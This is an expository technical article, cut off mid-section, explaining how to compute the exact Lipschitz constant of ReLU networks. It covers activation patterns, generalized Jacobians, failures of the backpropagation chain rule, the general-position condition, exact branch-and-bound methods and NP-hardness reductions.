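# Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks: NP-hardness and mixed-integer programming

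## What is the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, and what does it mean to compute it exactly?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5, and no number below 5 gives the same guarantee. In machine learning, the constant measures how sensitive a neural network is to small disturbances. An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a low enough Lipschitz constant rules that out for changes up to a known size. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, also list uses in proving theorems about how well a classifier generalizes to new data, certifying that a model treats similar people similarly, and training Wasserstein GANs,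 which are generative models in which one component network must have a bounded constant.

A ReLU network alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with the function max(0, z), which acts on each coordinate separately. The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the largest number in a finite list, so a computer could always find it given enough time, but the length of the list makes this difficult.

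### Norms and regions

The constant depends on how one measures distance. For a function $f$ from $d$ inputs to $m$ outputs, Jordan and Dimakis take any norm $\alpha$ for inputs, any norm $\beta$ for outputs and an open region $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs, and write $L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal{X})$ for the local Lipschitz constant. It is the supremum (the least upper bound) of the ratio

$$\frac{\|f(y)-f(x)\|_\beta}{\|y-x\|_\alpha}$$

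over all pairs of different inputs $x$ and $y$ in the region.

When $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole space, this is the global constant. The local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller. It is the relevant constant when only inputs close to a particular photograph matter.

Three input norms matter most. The infinity-norm of a change is its largest absolute coordinate, so a change of size 0.1 may shift every pixel by 0.1. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a change of size 0.1 is a total divided among the pixels. The 2-norm is Euclidean length. Most of the theory concerns networks with a single output, where the size of the output change is its absolute value and only the input norm must be chosen. "The Lipschitz constant in norm p" therefore refers to the input norm. A classifier with many outputs can be treated as a single-output network by subtracting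 one class's score from another's. When the output is a vector, both norms must be specified, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write $K_{p\to q}$ for the constant with input norm p and output norm q.

Depth conventions in papers also differ from everyday usage. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) call a network with one hidden layer a 2-layer network because it has two affine maps.

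### From a supremum to a finite maximum

A ReLU unit that receives a positive number passes it on unchanged (the unit is on), and one that receives a negative number outputs zero (it is off). The list of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, every unit simply multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. With one hidden layer the network then becomes

$$f(x)=w^\top D\,(Wx+b)+c,$$

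where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. This is an affine function of $x$ with gradient $W^\top D\,w$. More hidden layers put more matrices into the product, with one such $D$ for each layer. So a ReLU network is linear (strictly, affine) on each region of inputs that share a pattern, and the pieces join without jumps because max(0, z) is zero at the moment of switching. With one hidden layer, each unit switches along a flat hyperplane, and the hyperplanes cut the input space into polyhedra. In deeper networks the switching surfaces of later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones.

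For a single output, the Lipschitz constant in norm p is the largest dual norm of the gradient over these regions:

$$L_p(f)=\max_{C}\|a_C\|_{q},\qquad \|a\|_{q}=\max_{\|v\|_p\le 1}|a^\top v|,$$

where $a_C$ is the gradient on region $C$. The dual norm is the most that a linear function with gradient $a$ can change when the input moves by at most 1. If the infinity-norm measures the move, every coordinate can shift by 1 in the helpful direction, and the result is the sum of the absolute entries, which is the 1-norm of $a$. If the 1-norm measures it, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest entry, which gives the infinity-norm of $a$. The 2-norm is its own dual.

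Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The easy half shows that the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the dual norm $\|a_C\|_q$ for every region $C$. A small step $h$ from an interior point of $C$ changes the output by exactly $a_C^\top h$, and in the best direction the ratio of output change to input change equals $\|a_C\|_q$.

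For the other half, let $x$ and $y$ be any two inputs and let $h=y-x$. The straight segment from $x$ to $y$ crosses finitely many regions, which divide it into pieces at breakpoints $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_k=1$. On the piece inside region $C_j$, the output changes by $(t_j-t_{j-1})\,a_{C_j}^\top h$, which is at most $(t_j-t_{j-1})\,M\,\|h\|_p$ in absolute value, where $M$ is the largest dual norm in the list. The lengths $t_j-t_{j-1}$ add up to 1, so the total change is at most $M\|h\|_p$. The bound holds because the slope between two points is a weighted average of the slopes along the segment, which cannot exceed the largest of those slopes.

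When the network has several outputs, the Jacobian matrix replaces the gradient, and the Jacobian's operator norm (the most it can stretch a vector of length 1) replaces the dual norm.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs and three hidden units:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

Three units could have eight on/off patterns, but only six occur here. The units switch along three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six wedges, each with its own pattern.

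| Unit x₁+x₂ | Unit x₁−x₂ | Unit x₁ | Gradient | Its 1-norm | Its 2-norm | Its infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | on | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | off | (1, 1) | 2 | √2 | 1 |
| off | off | off | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | off | (1, −1) | 2 | √2 | 1 |
| off | on | on | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | on | off | (2, 0), infeasible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
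| off | off | on | (−1, 0), infeasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two gaps occur because $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ add up to $2x_1$. When both have the same sign, $x_1$ has that sign too, so the third unit must be on if they are positive and off if they are negative. A pattern is feasible if some open set of inputs produces it, and only feasible patterns count towards the constant. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest gradient norm in the first six rows, using the 1-norm of the gradient for inputs in the infinity-norm and vice versa. It is 2 in the infinity-norm, √2 in the 2-norm and 1 in the 1-norm.

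The segment from (−2, 1) to (1, 1), which has length 3, illustrates the averaging in the proof. The output stays at 0 for the first unit of distance, rises to 1 over the second, and stays there over the third. The overall ratio of output change to distance is 1/3, the average of the slopes 0, 1 and 0.

A local Lipschitz constant can be smaller than the global one. On the half-plane $x_1>0$ only the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) occur, so the local constant there is 1 in all three norms, half the global value in the infinity-norm. The region has to be convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. Jordan and Dimakis state their version of the formula for any open region, but it can fail when the region is not convex. Suppose the region consists of two tiny discs, centred at (−1.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 2.1). The gradients on them are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the largest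 1-norm is 1, and the formula gives 1 as the infinity-norm constant. Yet the output rises from 0 at the first centre to 2.1 at the second, which is 1.2 away in the infinity-norm, a ratio of 1.75. The straight path between the discs leaves the region and crosses the wedge where the gradient is (1, 1). Luo and colleagues require convexity in their lemma for smooth functions. The error does not affect the algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis, because it works over polytopes, which are convex.

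### Bounds that skip the hard part

Taking the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, feasible or not, gives an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux write down this all-patterns bound for networks of any depth by letting every unit's derivative vary freely, even in combinations that no input produces. In the example, the infeasible gradient (2, 0) raises the bound to 2 in every norm.

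An upper bound that is easier to compute multiplies the norms of the layers. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. A ReLU layer contributes a factor of 1, and in the 2-norm an affine map contributes the spectral norm of its matrix, which is the largest singular value. In the example, the hidden layer's matrix has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) and spectral norm √3. The output weights (1, 1, −1) also have norm √3, so the bound is 3. The same method works in the other norms.

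| Input norm | Exact constant | All-patterns bound | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2-norm | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 3 |
| 1-norm | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the infinity-norm, the all-patterns bound is exact in this example because the feasible gradient (1, 1) ties with (2, 0). This is not guaranteed in general, and one cannot tell from the bound alone whether it is exact.

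Sampling instead gives a lower bound on the constant, namely the largest gradient norm found at many random inputs. The bound is valid provided no sample falls exactly on a boundary, where backpropagation can return a vector that is not a gradient of the function. In the example, the two wedges with gradient norm √2 fill a quarter of the plane, so a few dozen samples will almost certainly hit one. But a network with thousands of units may have its largest gradient in a region so small that random sampling never finds it.

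The exact value matters because an upper bound may be far too large and a sampled value may be too small. Suppose a system accepts an input when $f(x)>0$, and the input is (−1, 2), where $f=1$. Dividing the output by the Lipschitz constant gives a safe distance, meaning that no smaller change to the input can bring the output down to zero. The exact constant √2 gives a safe distance of about 0.71. This is the largest possible, since (−1.5, 1.5) is exactly that far away and has $f=0$. The product bound of 3 guarantees only 0.33. Sampling that missed the two steep wedges would give a constant of 1 and therefore an incorrect safe distance of 1.

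### What counts as an exact answer

A constant such as √2 has no finite decimal expansion, so complexity theorists replace "compute the value" with a yes/no question. Scaman and Virmaux ask, given the weight matrices of a network with one hidden layer and a threshold $\ell$, whether the Lipschitz constant is at most $\ell$. Froese and colleagues ask whether it is at least a given number. Being able to answer either question for every threshold is enough to approximate the constant to any precision. In the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, rational weights give rational gradients, so the constant is rational and can be written exactly as a fraction.

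The formula above gives an exact algorithm: list all the regions, compute the gradient on each, and keep the largest dual norm. Froese and colleagues show that for networks with $n$ units per hidden layer this takes about $n^{kd}$ steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network, where $k$ is the number of hidden layers and $d$ the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, a network with 20 units and two inputs has at most 211 regions, while one with 100 units and ten inputs can have more than 19 trillion.

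### The vocabulary of hardness, and what it rests on

Complexity theory addresses whether any method is fundamentally better than listing regions. In this field, an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the task of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed clique is easy, but nobody knows a way of finding one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

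A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. One can prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard by showing how to turn any instance of a known NP-hard problem, such as finding a clique, into a network whose Lipschitz constant determines the answer.

The NP-hardness of computing the exact value would matter less if a good estimate were easy to get. An algorithm has approximation factor $c$ if its answer is within a ratio of $c$ of the true value on every instance. The product bound is off by a ratio of about 2.1 on the running example, but the factor depends on the worst instance. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of its layers' spectral norms is 2. The product bound therefore has no finite approximation factor, and neither does any other method that can return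 a positive number for a constant function.

A finer classification of difficulty is useful when one part of the input is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs $d$ if some algorithm solves it in time $g(d)$ times a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on $d$. Even if $g$ grows very fast, keeping $d$ out of the exponent can greatly reduce the running time. With $d=10$ and $n=1000$, an algorithm that takes $2^d n^2$ steps needs about a billion, while one that takes $n^d$ steps needs $10^{30}$. A problem is W[1]-hard if its fixed-parameter tractability would imply that of every problem in the class W[1], which includes finding a clique of size $k$ with $k$ as the parameter. Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

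All of these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions: P ≠ NP for NP-hardness, and, for W[1]-hardness, the stronger assumption that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. Both questions were still open in early December 2026. In his post of 3 December, Fortnow treats P versus NP as open and predicts that no proof will come in his lifetime.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption this literature used heavily, has been refuted. It held that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations, cannot be solved in time $2^{o(n)}$ for $n$ variables. In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic followed with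 its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Earlier in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) had refuted two conjectures about the best running times for easier problems, but the hardness proofs for Lipschitz constants do not use those conjectures.

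The refutation of ETH removes the stated premise of two kinds of result. Jordan and Dimakis assume ETH in their theorem on approximation, although Froese and colleagues describe the same result as NP-hardness, which does not need ETH. Froese and colleagues also assume ETH when they argue that listing all regions is essentially the best one can do. That conclusion may well still be true, but it now lacks support. The new algorithm does not directly help compute Lipschitz constants either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new even for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3SAT creates too many variables.

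In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch proposes a weaker replacement for ETH: for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. ETH also used to imply the assumption behind W[1]-hardness, which now has to be assumed separately. Researchers still use W[1]-hardness. In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, posted two weeks after the refutation, Siam (2026) cites it as evidence that a problem is intractable. Instead of appealing to ETH as usual, Siam observes that a faster algorithm would improve on even the new one for 3SAT.

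## Why is it not enough to take the largest gradient that backpropagation returns?

Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input, multiplying the derivatives of the layers together. For a ReLU network, the result is correct at almost every input. It can be wrong where some unit receives exactly zero, because ReLU has no derivative there and the software substitutes a fixed number, usually 0. Random sampling almost never hits such an input, but an exact algorithm searches for the largest gradient over all inputs. If backpropagation returns a gradient larger than the true maximum at even one input, the algorithm's answer will be too large.

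### Derivatives at a kink

By Rademacher's theorem, any function with a finite Lipschitz constant is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, such as a line in the plane. For a ReLU network this is clear without the theorem, because the exceptions lie on the boundaries between linear regions. In 1975 the mathematician Frank Clarke introduced a substitute for the derivative at the exceptional points, the generalized Jacobian. One takes all sequences of differentiable points $x_i$ that approach $x$, collects the limits of their Jacobians, and adds every weighted average of those limits:

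$$\delta_f(x)=\mathrm{conv}\Big\{\lim_{i\to\infty}J_f(x_i)\;:\;x_i\to x,\ f\text{ differentiable at }x_i\Big\}.$$

ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its generalized Jacobian at zero is the interval [0, 1]. In the running example, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, six wedges meet at the origin. The convex hull of their gradients is the rectangle with corners (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 1).

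Theorem 1 of Jordan and Dimakis states that, for any Lipschitz continuous function with any number of outputs and any choice of norms,

$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal{X})=\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \sup_{G\in\delta_f(x)}\|G\|_{\alpha\to\beta},$$

where $\|G\|_{\alpha\to\beta}$ is the operator norm. The versions in earlier work on neural networks covered only smooth functions with a single output.

The proof first shows that we can ignore the averages. A norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex hull occurs at a corner, and the corners are limits of ordinary Jacobians. We therefore only need to consider points where $f$ is differentiable. The short-step argument for piecewise linear functions also applies at these points, so the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as every Jacobian norm.

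The proof of the other direction also follows $f$ along the segment from $x$ to $y$. Jordan and Dimakis reduce the output to a single number by choosing a vector $c$ with dual norm 1 (the dual of the output norm) such that $c^\top(f(y)-f(x))$ equals $\|f(y)-f(x)\|_\beta$. The one-variable function $h(t)=c^\top f(x+t(y-x))$ is Lipschitz, so its total change is the integral of its slope. If the slope never exceeds $M\|y-x\|_\alpha$, where $M$ is the supremum of the Jacobian norms, the theorem follows.

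That bound on the slope needs an argument, because the whole segment may consist of exceptional points. In the running example, the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2) runs along the line where the third unit switches. Jordan and Dimakis cover this case with a lemma, but their proof has a gap because they choose a nearby differentiable point for one step length and then shrink the step while holding the point fixed. The lemma is still true. By Fubini's theorem, almost every parallel copy of the segment meets the exceptional set in a set of length zero, so the bound holds on those copies. Some of these copies lie arbitrarily close to the original segment, so the bound holds there too, by the continuity of $f$.

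One can even leave out any set of measure zero when taking the supremum of the gradient norm. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves this for convex regions, and also proves that the chain rule gives a ReLU network's true gradient almost everywhere. The largest gradient that backpropagation returns would therefore be the right answer if one could skip the inputs where it does not return the true gradient, and including them can only make the answer too large.

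### How the chain rule fails

Jordan and Dimakis illustrate the failure with a roundabout way of writing the identity function:

$$I(x)=2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The function $f(x)=2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is $2x-x$ for positive $x$ and $2x+|x|$ for negative $x$, both of which equal $x$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At $x=0$ the chain rule gives $2-s-s$, where $s$ is the value the software uses for the derivative of ReLU at zero. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets $s=0$ and returns 2. A program that kept the largest returned slope, including the one at 0, would report twice the true constant.

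The mistake comes from treating the two units as independent. One switches on exactly when the other switches off, so on either side of zero, one unit has derivative 0 and the other has derivative 1.

No single value of $s$ works for every function. The function $I$ requires $s=1/2$, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ requires $s$ to be 0 or 1, because it is zero everywhere and the chain rule gives it the slope $s^2-s$ at $x=0$. Backpropagation can also return too small a slope. For example, Dirksen and colleagues note that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, another form of the identity, gets slope 0 at zero. This does not affect the maximum, because backpropagation returns the correct slope at all the neighbouring points.

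"Almost everywhere" also means little on a computer, whose finitely many numbers form a set of measure zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, construct a program that computes $x$ plus a constant but whose chain-rule derivative is wrong at every number the machine can represent. For each of those numbers, the program has a pair of ReLU units that switch there. Nobody would train such a network, but it shows that an error set of measure zero is not enough to guarantee correct derivatives on a computer.

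### General position

To find out when the chain rule is reliable, Jordan and Dimakis consider every value it could produce. Each unit whose input is exactly zero may use any number from 0 to 1 as its derivative, independently of the others. They write $\nabla^{\#}f(x)$ for the resulting set. For the function $I$ at zero, this set is the interval [0, 2], while the generalized Jacobian contains only 1.

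Their condition for avoiding such discrepancies is that the network be in general position. Let $K_i$ be the set of inputs at which unit $i$ receives exactly zero. A network with $d$ inputs is in general position if, for every set $S$ of units, the intersection of the corresponding $K_i$ is a finite, possibly empty, union of polytopes of dimension $d-|S|$. With two inputs, this means that each unit switches along straight or bent lines, the lines of two units meet only at isolated points, and the lines of three units never meet at a common point. With one input, no two units may switch at the same point. The two units in $I$ do, so $I$ is not in general position.

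Theorem 2 states that in general position $\nabla^{\#}f(x)=\delta_f(x)$ at every input. Most of the proof consists of showing that a point on exactly $k$ switching surfaces touches $2^k$ linear regions, one for each on/off combination of the $k$ units. For $k=1$ this is immediate. For larger $k$, by induction, the point touches $2^{k-1}$ regions of the network without the deepest of the $k$ units. Near the point, the other $k-1$ surfaces intersect in a flat piece $P$ of dimension $d-k+1$, which lies on the boundary of all these regions. The deepest unit's surface cannot contain $P$, because general position requires the intersection of all $k$ surfaces to have a lower dimension than $P$. It therefore crosses $P$ and cuts each of these regions in two.

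So whenever the chain rule assigns 0 or 1 to each undecided unit, the result is a gradient that the network has on some open set next to the point. Values between 0 and 1 produce only weighted averages of those gradients, because the chain-rule product is linear in each unit's derivative separately. Allowing these values therefore doesn't change the largest norm.

Equality of the sets is slightly too strong a claim once there are two hidden layers. Consider

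$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\big)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

at the origin (a unit that is always on can carry the last term through the second layer). With derivatives $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the inner and outer units, the chain rule returns $(s_1(s_2-\tfrac12),\,s_2)$. These points form a bow tie, whereas the generalized Jacobian is the parallelogram around it. The point (1/4, 1/2), for example, belongs only to the parallelogram. The two shapes have the same four corners, so the maximum norm agrees and the formula for the Lipschitz constant stands.

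The usual chain rules for generalized derivatives assume a property called regularity, which even $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)^2$ lacks, but the counting argument does not use it. Because regularity can fail, one reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis doubted that general position was sufficient, but accepted the condition after the authors replied.

By Theorem 3, the networks outside general position have measure zero among all networks of a given architecture. The proof adds units one at a time. A new unit violates the condition only if its switching surface contains a piece of some existing intersection. There are finitely many such pieces, and for fixed weights each rules out a single value of the new unit's bias (the constant that the unit adds to its weighted inputs). A bias drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting one of these values.

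Biases have a similar effect in training, where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, backpropagation returns the true derivative with respect to the weights wherever it exists and an element of the generalized Jacobian elsewhere. This guarantee does not extend to derivatives with respect to the inputs, because changing an input shifts many units together.

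### A constant that jumps

The three switching lines of the running example all pass through the origin, so the network is not in general position. At the origin, the chain rule may return any vector $(s_1+s_2-s_3,\ s_1-s_2)$ with each $s_i$ between 0 and 1. These vectors fill a hexagon made up of the rectangle found above and two triangles with tips at (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which are the gradients of the two infeasible patterns. When inputs are measured in the 1-norm, the size of a gradient is its largest absolute entry. The maximum size is 1 over the rectangle and 2 over the hexagon. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's mixed-integer program based on Theorem 2, allows a unit with zero input to be either on or off, so it would return 2 for this network.

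A small bias on the third unit moves its line away from the origin and restores general position. The result depends on the direction of the shift.

| Third unit | Patterns that occur | Constant in the infinity-norm | Constant in the 2-norm | Constant in the 1-norm | Chain-rule maximum for the 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 6 | 2 | √2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + 0.1) | 7 | 2 | √2 | 1 | 1 |
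| ReLU(x₁ − 0.1) | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With ReLU(x₁ + 0.1), the line moves left and creates a small triangle where only the third unit is on. The gradient there is (−1, 0), which changes none of the constants. With ReLU(x₁ − 0.1), the line moves right and creates a triangle where the first two units are on and the third is off. The gradient there is (2, 0). The output rises from 0 to 0.2 along the segment from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), so the constant in the 1-norm is 2.

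The Lipschitz constant does not depend on the size of the shift. With a bias of −0.000001 it is still 2, although no output of the network changes by more than 0.000001 and the steep triangle has an area of $10^{-12}$. A safe distance computed by dividing the output by the Lipschitz constant would fall by half, although the network would behave the same for any practical purpose.

A tiny change to the weights can make the Lipschitz constant jump only upward. If two inputs nearly attain the constant, the change barely alters their outputs, so the ratio of output distance to input distance stays close to what it was. The constant can rise suddenly because a new region can appear. Dirksen and colleagues use the related fact that adding biases of any size to a bias-free network never lowers its Lipschitz constant, because far from the origin the biases become negligible and the slopes of the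 original network reappear.

The chain rule's answer of 2 is wrong for this network but still informative. Suppose several units receive exactly zero at some input. Arbitrarily small changes to their biases, made layer by layer, can switch these units on or off at that input in any combination. Every extreme answer of the chain rule is therefore the true gradient of a network that differs only by such a change. If someone has rounded the biases or knows them only approximately, 2 is arguably the more useful number.

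### Which networks violate the condition

A network with random initial weights and freely trained biases will almost certainly be in general position. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, does not necessarily change this, because the argument for Theorem 3 works with any fixed weights as long as the biases avoid finitely many values. General position may fail when the biases are all zero, shared or rounded.

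Bias-free networks are the clearest case, because all the switching surfaces of their first hidden layer pass through the origin. They violate the condition as soon as that layer has more units than there are inputs. At the origin every unit in every layer receives zero, so the chain rule may return the gradient of any on/off pattern, and the largest of these gradients gives the all-patterns bound. A program that maximizes over chain-rule gradients on a region around the origin may therefore take exponential time and still return this bound, even though it includes infeasible patterns.

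The proof of Theorem 3 also assumes that each unit has its own bias, but convolutional layers use one bias for many outputs, as Lee and colleagues point out. If the three units of the running example shared a bias $b$, their lines would meet at $(-b, 0)$ for every value of $b$, so changing $b$ would not separate them. Convolutional networks with generic filters may still satisfy the condition, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

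Quantization stores the parameters with few bits, which makes exact coincidences much more likely. Lee and colleagues bound how often a closely related event occurs, in which the output is not differentiable in the parameters at a given input. For ReLU networks with separate biases, this happens for at most a share of parameter settings equal to the number of units divided by the number of representable values. There are about 4 billion representable values with 32 bits but at most 65,536 with 16 bits, so the 16-bit bound is vacuous for a network with that many units. In the worst case, the bound is tight to within a factor of 2.

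Hand-built networks often violate the general position assumption. For example, they commonly pass a signed number x through a ReLU layer by splitting it into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), two units that both switch where x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis drop the assumption in their theorem on the hardness of approximation, which covers networks "not necessarily in general position".

Another reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis asked how one would verify general position and how much computation that would take. The reviewer suggested that one could in principle add Gaussian noise to the weights, but worried about the effect on accuracy. Noise can also change the constant one wants to compute. In the running example, independent Gaussian noise on the three biases, however small, leaves the 1-norm constant at 1 with probability one half and raises it to 2 otherwise. Checking individual inputs is not easy either.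 Lee and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a network is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard in general.

### What later exact methods assume

Later methods avoid the condition by working with regions instead of points. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) splits the input region according to whether a unit receives a strictly positive or strictly negative number. Any region that remains after all the splits is open, and no unit receives zero inside it, so the Jacobian there is ordinary. In the running example, the pattern with gradient (2, 0) would need $x_1+x_2>0$, $x_1-x_2>0$ and $x_1<0$, which is impossible. The origin would satisfy all three if the inequalities were not strict.

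*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends this approach to every network that computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Splittgerber uses Theorem 1 of Jordan and Dimakis, which does not need general position, to show that the Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm among the linear pieces whose regions have a non-empty interior. However, the algorithm's feasibility test uses non-strict inequalities and checks only whether the region is non-empty. As written, the algorithm would accept the region that contains only the origin and report 2 again.

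A linear program can test whether a pattern's region has an interior. It finds the largest margin $t$ by which all the inequalities can hold, and the pattern is feasible exactly when this $t$ is positive. For the pattern with gradient (2, 0), the first two conditions give $x_1\ge t$ and the third gives $x_1\le -t$, so the largest margin is 0 and the pattern is infeasible. If the third unit were ReLU(x₁ − 0.1), the largest margin would be 0.05 and the pattern would be feasible.

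Numerical solvers can still accept a false activation pattern, because they tolerate tiny constraint violations. Bhowmick and colleagues used a solver with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ and warn that, in very rare cases, this may make the reported constant too large. Adding a third unit ReLU(x₁ + 10⁻⁹) puts the running example in general position with a 1-norm constant of 1, but at the origin the false pattern violates its constraints by only $10^{-9}$. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ could accept that pattern and return 2. Ruling this out requires exact rational arithmetic, or a separate check that the region of each maximizing pattern has a nonempty interior.

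## Why is the problem NP-hard with only one hidden layer?

Even if backpropagation returns the correct gradient on every linear region, an exact algorithm still has to find the region where the gradient norm is largest. A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units can have as many as $2^n$ regions. In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the largest gradient norm in polynomial time on every such network.

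Theorem 2 of their paper states that it is NP-hard to decide whether a bias-free network $f(x)=M_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_1x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\ell$ in the 2-norm. The problem is hard because the units interact. Switching a unit on adds its weights to the gradient, which can lengthen the gradient or cancel part of it, depending on which other units are on.

### The reduction from quadratic optimization

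The proof starts from the problem of minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube. Flipping the sign turns this into maximizing a convex one:

$$\max_{0\le\sigma_k\le 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{d}(h_i^\top\sigma)^2=\max_{0\le\sigma_k\le 1}\ \sigma^\top H\sigma,\qquad H=\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_ih_i^\top,$$

where $H$ has full rank. A convex function on a cube is largest at a corner, and a corner is a list of zeros and ones, just like an activation pattern.

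Scaman and Virmaux make $h_i$ the $i$-th column of $M_1$, so that it lists the weights from input $i$ to all the hidden units. For $M_2$ they take a row of ones. Under the pattern $\sigma$ the gradient is then $(h_1^\top\sigma,\dots,h_d^\top\sigma)$, and its squared 2-norm is exactly the quantity to maximize. (Their supplement drops the square at one point and equates the sum with the norm itself, which does no harm.)

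Only feasible patterns count towards the Lipschitz constant, whereas the quadratic problem allows every corner. The full-rank condition makes every pattern feasible. Since $H=M_1M_1^\top$, full rank means that $M_1$ is surjective, so for any list of numbers, some input sends exactly those numbers to the hidden units. To get a given pattern, one can pick positive numbers for the units that should be on and negative numbers for the rest.

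For example, $h_1=(2,-1)$ and $h_2=(0,1)$ give the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. All four activation patterns occur, with gradients (0, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is 2, attained when only the first unit is on. Turning on the second unit as well reduces the gradient's norm to √2.

Bodlaender, Gritzmann and colleagues had already proved in *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* (1990) that this full-rank form of the quadratic problem, maximizing a positive definite quadratic form over 0/1 vectors, is NP-hard.

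### The longest sum of a subset

The full-rank condition turns out to be unnecessary when all the output weights are positive. Consider

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x),$$

where $a_r$ contains the incoming weights of unit $r$. Any positive output weights other than 1 can move inside the ReLU, so this form loses nothing. The vectors $a_r$ generate a zonotope $Z$, the set of all sums $\sum_r\lambda_ra_r$ with each $\lambda_r$ between 0 and 1. Two vectors in the plane generate a parallelogram, and more vectors generate a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give a short proof that

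$$L_2(f)=\max_{z\in Z}\|z\|_2=\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big\|\sum_{r=1}^{n}s_ra_r\Big\|_2 .$$

The Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of the zonotope, which is also the length of the longest vector formed by summing a subset of the $a_r$.

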